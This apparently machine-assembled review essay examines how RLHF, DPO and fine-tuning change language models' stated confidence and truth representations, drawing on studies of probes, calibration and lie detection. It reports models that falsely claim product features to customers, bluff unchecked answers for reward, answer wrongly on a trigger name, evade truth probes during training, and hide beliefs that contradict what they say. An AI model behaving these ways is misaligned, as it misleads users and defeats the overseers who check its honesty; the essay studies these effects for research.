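In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated an online shop. A customer sees three products with their prices and asks for one feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant's prompt also contains a table of the products' features. For the cheapest product, the table lists the requested feature as present, lists it as absent, or leaves it out, with 1,200 scenarios of each kind.

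The study compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In a published example, the study's other model, Llama-2-7B, already answers like a polite assistant before this training, so the comparison probably isolates what RLHF adds to a chat model. A separate language model judged whether each reply claimed that the cheapest product had the feature. The last column of the table gives the increase in log-odds, calculated from the percentages.

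| Feature in the assistant's table | Claimed present, before RLHF | Claimed present, after RLHF | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 1.8 |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% | 3.0 |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 2.8 |

False claims rose about as much in Llama-2-7B, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the table didn't mention the feature and from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was absent. In Llama-3-8B, the association between the table and the claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, as measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

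The table suggests a milder change than Liang and colleagues describe when they say that the model's behaviour became largely indifferent to the truth. The trained model's claims still depended on the evidence, but it needed far less evidence to claim that a feature was present. Training mainly raised the log-odds of a positive claim in all three conditions, much like raising b in a readout of the form au + b. The gap in log-odds between present and absent features shrank only from 4.0 to 3.0. When the trained model said that a feature was absent, it was right about 79% of the time, compared with 75% before training.

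### What the Bullshit Index measures

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Liang and colleagues turn this into a number by correlating a model's claims with what they call its internal belief:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ · √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for statements it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of belief across all statements, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. An index of 0 means the model's claims either follow its beliefs perfectly or contradict them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means claims and beliefs are uncorrelated. After RLHF the index was 0.285 higher (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

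The index can rise this much even if the model hasn't become indifferent to the truth. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims that a statement is true whenever its belief is above 0.5. The index is then 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, belief still determines every claim, but the index rises to 0.48. This happens because the model now calls 90% of statements true, and a correlation is weaker when one of its variables hardly varies.

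The choice of test cases can affect the index for the same reason. Liang and colleagues used another set of scenarios in which the facts were always unfavourable, and GPT-4o-mini had an index of 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987. Accurate beliefs would be low in every one of these scenarios, leaving little variation for claims to track.

### Uncommitted or confused?

Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF weakened the model's tendency to report the truth without making it much worse at identifying what was true. Their evidence is that the trained model made positive claims much more often, even when its measured belief in them was low.

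The experiment measures belief as the probability of the first token when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the feature. This probability is also an output, and RLHF can shift it, as it did in the models whose overconfidence was corrected by adjusting a single temperature. The experiment therefore compares two readouts, the model's claims in a sales conversation and its multiple-choice answers. If the answers stayed accurate while the claims became inflated, RLHF probably did not change a signal that both depend on. That supports the view that RLHF changed the readout, but less directly than a frozen probe on the hidden states would.

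The evidence is also stronger for features the table lists as absent than for features it leaves out. The model can look up a listed feature again for every question, so it would be surprising if RLHF had destroyed its access to the fact. When the table leaves a feature out, the model has to estimate how likely it is to be present. RLHF could have made that estimate more optimistic, which would be a change in internal uncertainty.

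The kinds of misleading reply that became more common fit the authors' reading. Paltering, or misleading someone with literally true statements, rose by 57.8% in the shop, and its estimated harm to customers nearly doubled. Choosing true statements that mislead is easier for a model that represents the facts accurately. However, a language model labeled the replies, and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly.

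### When multiple-choice answers collapse

One-sided training can change a model's multiple-choice answers so much that they are no longer a useful measure of what it knows. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each expressing one end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to favour one end, using SFT on three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. Each run applied only one method to a fixed starting model, so the effects of the methods can be told apart.

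With all three methods, the models increasingly chose the favoured end on new questions and became worse at choosing the other end when told to. The researchers also tested whether the models could recognise which option matched a description of one end. Performance on this test fell along with the ability to follow instructions, and both were near zero when SFT on Llama-3.1 finished. Someone who saw only these answers would conclude that the model no longer understood the opposing view.

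The model probably still had much of the knowledge that seemed lost. A few more SFT updates on recognition questions raised both abilities above 90% on questions outside the training set, while the model mostly kept its trained preference. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing option could still generate arguments for it in free text. The extra training might have taught the distinction from scratch, but such a fast recovery on new questions suggests that much of it was still there. Dierking and colleagues tested recovery only after SFT, so it is not known whether knowledge that seems lost after RLHF or DPO returns as easily.

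This weakens the case for treating a multiple-choice probability as a belief. It also shows that the error can go in either direction, because a model's answers can look confused even when the model still contains the information.

### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding a model for agreeing with false statements damages its calibration on ordinary questions. Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO for 750 steps. It received 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words that express certainty. A control model was instead trained on correct trivia answers with supervised fine-tuning.

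Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, calibration error was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 after SFT and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. The difference between the first and last figures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

Sahoo also corrected each model's probabilities with a method more flexible than a single temperature:

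softmax(W log p + b),

where p is the list of probabilities for the four options, W is a 4 × 4 matrix and b is a list of four numbers. This correction can change the order of the options. It lowered the error to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for the SFT model, and Sahoo interprets the difference as damage that the correction can't undo. But the starting model's error after correction was 0.060, higher than either.

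The null result has at least two explanations. The training may have been too weak to overcome the starting model's tendency to correct planted answers, which it did in two of three sampled prompts. Or training may have changed how the model responds to a user's opinion without affecting its confidence when no user expresses one. The MMLU questions contained no planted answers, so they could not reveal such a change. Sahoo describes the starting weights as pretrained only but attributes the tendency to correct planted answers to instruction tuning, so the experiment probably shows the effect of reinforcement learning on a chat model.

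### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for the truth directly in models' hidden states. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. When checking addition, for example, the models accept a sum whose first digit is one too high if the name is Bob. They trained eight models on each of 12 such tasks, for a total of 96 "quirky" models. They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, so the results do not show what effect a reward would have.

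The researchers fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured success as the share of a gap that a probe recovered:

(AUROC − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

The ceiling comes from a probe fitted to the correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers fitted it only on Alice's easy questions and tested it on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

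These figures come from the earliest layer at which a probe worked nearly as well as at its best layer, usually around the middle of the network. In later layers, probes fitted on Alice's prompts sometimes failed to transfer to Bob's and predicted his wrong answers instead of the truth. The truth was still present in those layers, since a probe fitted with correct labels on Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's.

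The best method recovered 76% of the gap on hard questions after LoRA training and 69% after full fine-tuning of the same models. Experiments that use LoRA may therefore slightly overstate how well a truth representation survives ordinary training.

A more basic limit is that a quirky model has to answer Alice correctly. Training rewards it for working out the truth in half of its prompts, so the easiest solution may be to compute the truth every time and change the answer for Bob. If the reward never depended on the truth, training would do less to preserve that computation.

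Jayabahu's game is close to a reinforcement learning version of this experiment. The model received a reward of 1 for a true answer to an ally and 1.5 for a false answer to a rival, with penalties for the opposite answers. The results varied similarly with depth, as probes fitted on ally prompts detected the truth perfectly in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones. When the model had to work out the answer instead of reading it in the prompt, none of the versions tested deceived rivals reliably.

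### Rewarding a verdict that nobody checks

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model does have to work out the truth. Each problem gives some facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. The model answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. A checker gives a reward of 1 for a valid proof and r for a valid list. It also gives b for an answer of DERIVABLE without a valid proof, even if the goal does not follow. The researchers call a wrong answer of this kind a bluff.

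They began with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, gave it SFT on the task, and then trained it with GRPO, so a comparison across the GRPO run isolates reinforcement learning. Before the run, 77% of the model's lists were valid on problems whose proofs are two levels deep. If r is 1 and b is 0.9, an honest attempt earns 0.77 on average and a bluff earns 0.9. More generally, if p is the share of valid lists, honesty pays more when

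pr/b > 1.

Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that began above this threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything. Most runs that began below it did, but a few recovered because practice raised p before the model had stopped making honest attempts. To test this explanation, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, at the original success rate, instead of checking them. With pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with the checker recovered, while all four with random rewards ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything.

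Even when honesty had collapsed on these problems, a linear probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still detect whether the goal was derivable. This is the most direct evidence in this group of experiments that reinforcement learning can change what a model asserts without removing its internal representation of the truth. The probe was frozen, so it could not have succeeded by being refitted to a new direction, and the prompt did not state the answer.

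The probe might have been detecting the answer the model was about to give rather than the truth, since the two would often have agreed before training. But after a collapse, the model gives the same verdict on almost every problem, so a probe for the verdict would find little difference between problems. It could succeed only by detecting small differences in log-odds that no longer changed the answer.

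The mathematics of the reward helps to explain why the representation might survive. Let h be the probability that the model gives the honest verdict on a problem, and n the number of answers that GRPO samples. The expected push on the verdict is

(n − 1) h(1 − h) × (average reward for the honest verdict − average reward for the other).

With n = 8, the push is 1.75 times the difference in reward when h is 0.5, but only 0.07 times when h is 0.01. Once the model nearly always bluffs, the samples rarely contain both verdicts, and training almost stops pushing on the choice between them. There is then little pressure to erase the information that the verdict no longer uses. The reward for valid proofs also continues to favor working out what is derivable. The result concerns a yes-or-no fact, so it does not show whether a graded estimate of uncertainty would survive as well.

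### How preference training can bypass an old mechanism

Toxicity is a well-studied case in which preference training leaves an old mechanism in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a small base model, using pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They used no SFT, so the results isolate the effect of preference training.

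A feed-forward block in this model computes a sum over its neurons,

Σ_i σ(x · k_i) v_i,

where x is the hidden state, k_i determines when neuron i is active, v_i is the vector it writes, and σ here is an activation function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. Some neurons write vectors that promote toxic words. DPO reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed these vectors. Instead, small changes spread across earlier layers shifted the hidden state away from the regions that activate the toxic neurons. If x · k_i moves from 2 to −2, for example, the neuron falls almost silent although its own weights are the same.

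Lee and colleagues multiplied k_i by ten for seven toxic neurons to show that the toxic behaviour was still available, and the toxicity score returned to 0.458. This proves that the neurons still work, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by silencing them, because amplifying them would probably have made any version of the model more toxic.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later found that silencing toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity, so most of it must come from changes elsewhere in the network. The study set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in each of several pretrained models to their values in the DPO version. This accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction, depending on the model.

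If DPO affected uncertainty in the same way, it would change more than the readout. A neuron that adds an uncertainty signal to the hidden state might keep its weights but activate less often, leaving less of that signal for a probe to detect. Weights that survive training are therefore evidence that the signal could return, but not that it is still present.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that post-training disconnects political partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B without removing it. Tam measured where 84 prompts fell along a direction at layer 18 that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress. The standard deviation of their positions fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.070 in the Instruct model. Meta trained the Instruct model with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, but no reinforcement learning, so the result concerns those three methods combined.

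The experiment does not establish that the direction persisted from the base model. Tam fitted the probe on the Instruct model and applied it to the base model, the reverse of the usual order for a frozen probe, and acknowledges that the base model's scores may therefore not measure partisanship. Part of the narrowing could also come from the prompt format. The Instruct model's replies start a new sentence instead of completing the prompt, which suggests that the prompts were in chat format. If so, the last token was probably the same marker every time, which alone would make the hidden states more alike.

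Tam also pushed the hidden states along two directions associated with partisan content. The base model's text became partisan, while the Instruct model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training cut the connection between the representation and the output. The partisan score moved equally in both models, but adding a fixed vector guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the representation survived. In earlier work, Tam found that a push along the full partisan direction did change the Instruct model's text, so post-training may have weakened or changed the connection but did not cut it completely.

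### A probe as the source of preferences

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) took its training signal from hidden states. Wehner and Fritz sampled five responses to each toxic comment from the base model Gemma-3-1B and scored them with a probe at layer 20. The least toxic response became the preferred answer for DPO, and the most toxic became the rejected one. For comparison, they also built pairs with a classifier that uses only the text.

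The table shows how well probes detected toxicity in the hidden states after DPO. The frozen probes were fitted before DPO and were not used to choose the preference pairs.

| Source of preferences | Toxic responses | AUROC, frozen probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

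Before training, 23% of responses were toxic. The rate fell in every version, but probes could still detect toxicity, and they did so better when probes had chosen the pairs. The difference between the versions is uncertain because the researchers ran each only once and describe the results as noisy. They measured the toxicity rate on 100 prompts, so the three models produced only 11, 14 and 15 toxic responses. Another sign of noise is that the refitted probes did worse than the frozen ones in every case, when fitting a probe to the trained model should normally help.

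Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's preferences encourages the model to maintain the features that the probe detects. But they fixed the preference pairs before training, and the DPO loss uses only the text of the two responses, not the probe's score. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the model for preserving or hiding those features.

They also tried applying pressure directly, by adding the probe's toxicity score to the loss during SFT on toxic comments. When the loss used one probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary SFT, but refitted probes reached 0.973. The model had moved slightly away from the penalised direction but still encoded the toxicity information.

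Reinforcement learning can be a harder test for a probe, because the model keeps producing new responses and any that evade the probe earn a higher reward. Wehner and Fritz cite an experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning. The model in Yeung and Ramaswamy's Countdown experiment also learned to evade its correctness probe.

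## What the findings imply for reading a model's credence

A credence is a degree of belief that something is true. Researchers could try to read a post-trained model's credence in an answer from its output probability, that probability after temperature correction, the base model's probability, a frozen probe or a refitted probe. Only the frozen probe would track a change in the model's internal estimate, and only if training has not moved the direction that encodes that estimate. Philosophers dispute whether any of these numbers measures a belief.

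### Five candidate readings

A model's raw output probability is a good measure of its credence only if post-training did not change how the model converts its internal uncertainty into that probability. Any overconfidence in the output would then also be present inside the model. This assumption fails if the conversion now adds confidence to every answer, or if new computation raises the output probability without changing the original internal signal.

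Temperature correction assumes that the readout has only multiplied the internal log-odds by a constant. It fails if training added a constant instead, or if the change varies from question to question. The temperature is also fitted on questions with known answers, so the correction moves the output probability towards how often the model's answers are right, even if the model's internal estimate is different.

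The base model's probability can be used as an estimate of the post-trained model's credence if the internal signal is unchanged and the base model's readout is accurate. If post-training changed the signal or taught the model something new, the base model's probability is out of date.

A frozen probe works only if the signal keeps the same direction and zero point in the hidden states, and training can change either one without changing the model's estimate.

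A refitted probe is the least demanding way to read a model's credence, because it only requires the hidden states to contain some information about whether answers are right. It fails if that information has faded.

The example with output log-odds au + b shows how the readings differ. Suppose the base model has a = 1 and b = 0, u is calibrated, and answers with u = −2, 0 and 2 are equally common. Post-training either raises b to 2 or adds 2 to every u, without changing how often the answers are right. The table gives each reading for an answer that started at u = 0 and is right half the time.

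| Reading | Only b rises by 2 | u itself rises by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Output after temperature correction | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Base model's probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Frozen probe | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Refitted probe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The internal estimate itself | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The best temperature here is about 2.9. At that temperature, answers that are right 12%, 50% and 88% of the time get probabilities of 0.50, 0.67 and 0.80.

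The frozen probe matches the internal estimate in both columns. But if u stays at 0 while new computation adds 2 to the output by another route, the frozen probe reads 0.50 and the output is 0.88. Either number might be the model's credence, depending on which one affects the model's other behaviour, such as whether it hedges or checks its work.

### What a refitted probe and a base model estimate

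*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares a probe to someone who forecasts share prices using tips from an uncle. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip and does very well. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's tips, but they are the opposite of what he believes, and he still buys shares based on his own beliefs. Similarly, training adjusts a probe to produce accurate probabilities, whatever the model does with the same information.

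This is why the refitted probe reads 0.50 in the table even when the internal estimate is 0.88. The probe's 0.50 is more useful for catching wrong answers, but 0.88 is probably better for predicting whether the model will rely on the answer without checking it. Training a model to state a probe's score, as researchers did with Qwen3-14B, can therefore make its stated confidence more accurate without making it reflect the internal estimate more faithfully.

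The labels can also differ from what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a model may never have encountered the city of Bissau in training. If a researcher labels a statement about Bissau as true, the probe learns to treat a gap in the model's knowledge as a belief. Frozen probes have the same problem, because researchers fit them to labels on the base model. A frozen probe is still useful because it applies the same formula before and after training, so it can reveal a change even if its initial reading is wrong.

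A base model's probability has a different problem, because it is the probability that a certain text comes next. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a certain question repeat a myth. A base model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 matches the myth's frequency exactly, even though the myth is false. Good calibration on a set of trivia questions doesn't rule out such cases, because calibration is an average over many questions.

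The probability can be read as a credence about the world only if the prompt makes a correct answer the likely continuation and most answers to such questions in the pretraining text are correct. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues also assumes that pretraining has removed the errors that are easy to correct on each test set, not just on average over all text. They consider this plausible if questions like those in the test make up a reasonable share of the pretraining data. Trivia questions probably meet that condition, but unusual questions may not.

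### From token probabilities to propositions

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean it literally. They consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt that the usual methods would measure such credences correctly. One reason is that a model's output probabilities apply to tokens rather than to propositions, as credences do.

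Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The simplest rule equates its credence with the probability of the token "Yes". But "yes" and "sure" mean the same thing, so the rule should add their probabilities. The totals for agreement and denial then add up to less than 1, because irrelevant tokens also get some probability. Dividing the agreement total by the sum of the two totals solves this, but it ignores tokens such as "probably" and "perhaps", which also express a view. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question also changes these probabilities.

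The problem with "probably" affects comparisons of a model before and after post-training. Suppose a base model gives "Yes" 50%, "No" 20% and "probably" 30%. If preference training discourages hedging and moves the whole 30% to "Yes", the normalised probability of "Yes" rises from 0.71 to 0.80, even if only the model's style has changed.

Temperature causes a similar difficulty because the user chooses it. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary temperature is the one used in training, typically 1. By that standard, the raw output of Anthropic's RLHF model would be the correct measure of its credence, even though it is overconfident, and dividing the logits by 2.5 would distort that measure.

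They accept that probes find information about truth in hidden states but object that this information need not be a belief. A probe would also succeed if a model had something like desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. And a model could represent statements as true or false without representing degrees of confidence.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's beliefs from its behaviour. It adopts Goldstein and Lederman's view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. The paper tests whether beliefs attributed to language models predict their choices in new decision problems. It concludes that they do for highly capable models, at least in problems of this kind, and that the probabilities these models state in words are relatively good measures of belief.

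This provides the required rule for linking tokens to propositions, because a reading is good if it predicts what the model does. But it is awkward for anyone who hopes to find an accurate credence beneath an overconfident output. If a model's inflated stated confidence predicts its choices better than a calibrated probe does, then on this view the model really is overconfident. Someone defending the hidden credence could respond that stated confidence and choices might both depend on the same distorted readout.

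A model's stated probabilities may also be an unreliable measure of its credence. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni in which models reported credences that violated basic axioms of probability.

### Accuracy as a test of belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should be accurate and coherent, work the same way across subjects, and influence what the model does. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. None of them requires a model's beliefs to stay the same while training changes its weights, so a signal that shifted during post-training could still be a belief.

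The truth direction classifies simple facts accurately. The probe that Du and colleagues fitted on a base model classified between 81% and 99% of statements correctly in Llama's chat model. For graded credences, Herrmann and Levinstein set the higher standard that the probabilities should score well under a proper scoring rule. They also suggest including statements whose truth nobody could know, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". If a frozen probe read about 0.5 on such statements before post-training and 0.9 afterwards, that would be good evidence of internal overconfidence, provided that its readings for statements known to be false had not also risen.

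But a probe can be accurate without detecting truth. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on late layers of the base model LLaMA 30B, using true and false statements, almost none of them negated. The probes classified 81% to 83% of science statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. When they added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated science statements rose to only 53% to 60%.

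Poulis and colleagues later weakened this objection by finding that probes on the middle layers of newer models handle negation much better. The underlying problem is harder to remove, because researchers can only label uncontroversial statements, and many properties coincide with truth on those. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". If a probe tracks the second, its readings could change after preference training only because the training changed what an assistant may say.

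### Do probe readings obey the probability axioms?

Coherent credences obey the axioms of probability. For example, the credences in a statement and its negation should sum to 1. James Joyce proved that any credences that break the axioms have a coherent alternative with a lower total squared error, whatever the truth is. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. The squared errors sum to 0.40 if it rains and 0.80 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would reduce these totals to 0.32 and 0.72.

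*Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that this argument applies to systems whose goal is truth. A model that has only been pretrained has the task of predicting text, so according to the paper there is no reason to expect its credences to obey the axioms. Reinforcement learning could give a model the goal of truth if the reward penalises the squared error of stated confidence, as it did in Damani and colleagues' experiments.

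Coherence is too weak to identify beliefs by itself. Burns and colleagues had proposed a way of training probes without labels, which minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²,

where p₊ is the probe's probability for a statement and p₋ its probability for the negation. The first term rewards coherence, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on LLaMA 30B, the loss was very low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for positive statements and 0.04 for negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation.

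The second term also makes the method unsuitable for measuring credence. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent but have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values no matter how uncertain the model is.

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) proposes a more demanding version, with probes at several layers and many rephrasings of each statement. It suggests that if all the readings come close to a single probability distribution, we might say that the model "has beliefs" about those statements. This would exclude more of the superficial features, but not all of them. A probe that tracks whether a statement is both true and commonly believed could still pass, because the probability of that and the probability that the statement is false or not commonly believed also sum to 1.

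Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ran the most thorough test of coherence in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They fitted probes on 12 chat models to assign each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented things. They chose pairs of statements, P and x, where the probe classified P as true and did not classify x as false, then compared the probe's probabilities for P, x and the sentence "Given x, P".

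The coherence test uses a logic in which "Given x, P" is false only if P is false and x is not. The conditional therefore can't be more likely to be false than P is. In Llama-3.1-8B, 88% of the pairs about cities broke this rule, by an average of 0.05. At most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all four rules required for coherence in any combination of model and subject.

Most violations were small, however. The median change needed to make the probabilities in a pair coherent was 0.015 per probability for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the meanings of words. Some of this closeness is easy to achieve, because a probe that is confident and right about every statement is automatically coherent. Statements the models are unsure about would be a better test. Dies and colleagues also tested only pairs, and readings that are coherent in pairs may still be inconsistent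 as a whole.

Base models were nearly as close to coherence as the chat models made from them. Post-training as a whole therefore didn't create or destroy this approximate coherence, but the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning. Difference-in-means probes, which Du and colleagues used, were further from coherence than the main probes, particularly for cities and word meanings.

### Uniformity and use

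A uniform representation encodes truth in the same way whatever the subject. The truth direction partly meets this requirement, since the probes of Du and colleagues worked on kinds of statement they had not been fitted on. Results on negation, arithmetic and sycophantic answers suggest that this uniformity is limited. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement that better methods could make easier to meet. For instance, a model might represent the truth of complex statements at later layers than that of simple ones, and a method that read each kind at the right layer could still work for both.

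Role-play makes it harder to say what a uniform truth signal would represent. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), three models answered questions while playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. The researchers tested eight existing probes on 8,916 of the responses, and many failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. The assistant is also a character that post-training teaches a model to play, so a change in a probe's reading after post-training could reflect a change of character.

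Lying learned in training is also hard to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. The detectors that used hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. A detector that used the models' written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

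To meet the requirement of use, a belief should affect what the model does. Du and colleagues showed that steering along the truth direction changes whether a model labels a statement true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more convincing test, in which a user who wants to stay dry asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. That would show that the direction influences the model's advice as well as its true/false labels.

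Dies and colleagues provide weaker evidence that models use the probe's direction, by testing whether probe readings predict behaviour. They defined the stability of a belief P as the share of the other statements x for which the reading of "Given x, P" stays above a threshold. They paired statements that had nearly equal probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model's judgement of each three times. The model's confidence moved more on average for the less stable statements in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the difference was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11. The readings seem to contain some information about how firmly a model will hold to an answer, but a correlation doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

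### More confidence in its own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that a chat model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The researchers showed six open-weight models MMLU questions, each with one of its four options given as the answer, and asked whether that answer was right. In one version the answer was in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, and in the other it came from the user.

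The table gives the average increase in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer seemed to be the model's own.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The answers attributed to the model covered all four options for each question, so three quarters of them were wrong. Better answers can't explain the extra confidence, because the answers were the same in both versions. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer.

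If the output measured a single credence in the answer, it should not change by 16 to 27 points while the question, answer and weights stay the same. In the terms of the earlier example, either b or u depends on whose turn the answer is in. A temperature fitted to one version would also be wrong for the other.

The source of an answer may be evidence of whether it is correct, because a model that is usually right has some reason to trust an answer it seems to have chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers seemed to be its own, and to between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. They treat any total above 100% as inconsistent, since only one option can be right. But each option appeared in a separate conversation, so a model whose only information was that it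 is right 70% of the time could reasonably give 70% to its apparent choice in all four, for a total of 280%.

That defence is less convincing for some of the wrong answers. The models gave these answers near-zero confidence when the user proposed them, but as much as 60% when the answers seemed to be their own. The models could evidently detect that these answers were wrong, but this lowered their confidence much less in the second case.

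The researchers tested for this bias only in chat models, not base models, so post-training may not have caused it. They did compare six pairs of base and chat models on ordinary calibration. On average, calibration error rose by 13.1 percentage points with post-training and by another 2.7 with the chat format. Calibration error fell by 9.8 to 26.1 points, depending on the measure of confidence, when the researchers presented the model's answer as the user's.

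Repeating the test on the model's hidden states could show where the bias arises. A researcher would fit a truth probe on the base model, apply it unchanged to the chat model at the end of the answer, and compare the probe's output between the two versions of the conversation. If the output stayed the same while the stated confidence rose, the change of speaker would be affecting only how the model expresses its confidence. If the output also rose, the internal estimate might depend on who gave the answer, in which case there would be no single credence to recover.

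The markers for the two speakers' turns could also shift every hidden state in the same direction, which would change the reading without changing the model's estimate. Including obviously right or wrong answers would help detect this, because the speaker should barely affect the estimate for those. Running the same conversations through the base model as plain text would show whether the bias existed before post-training.
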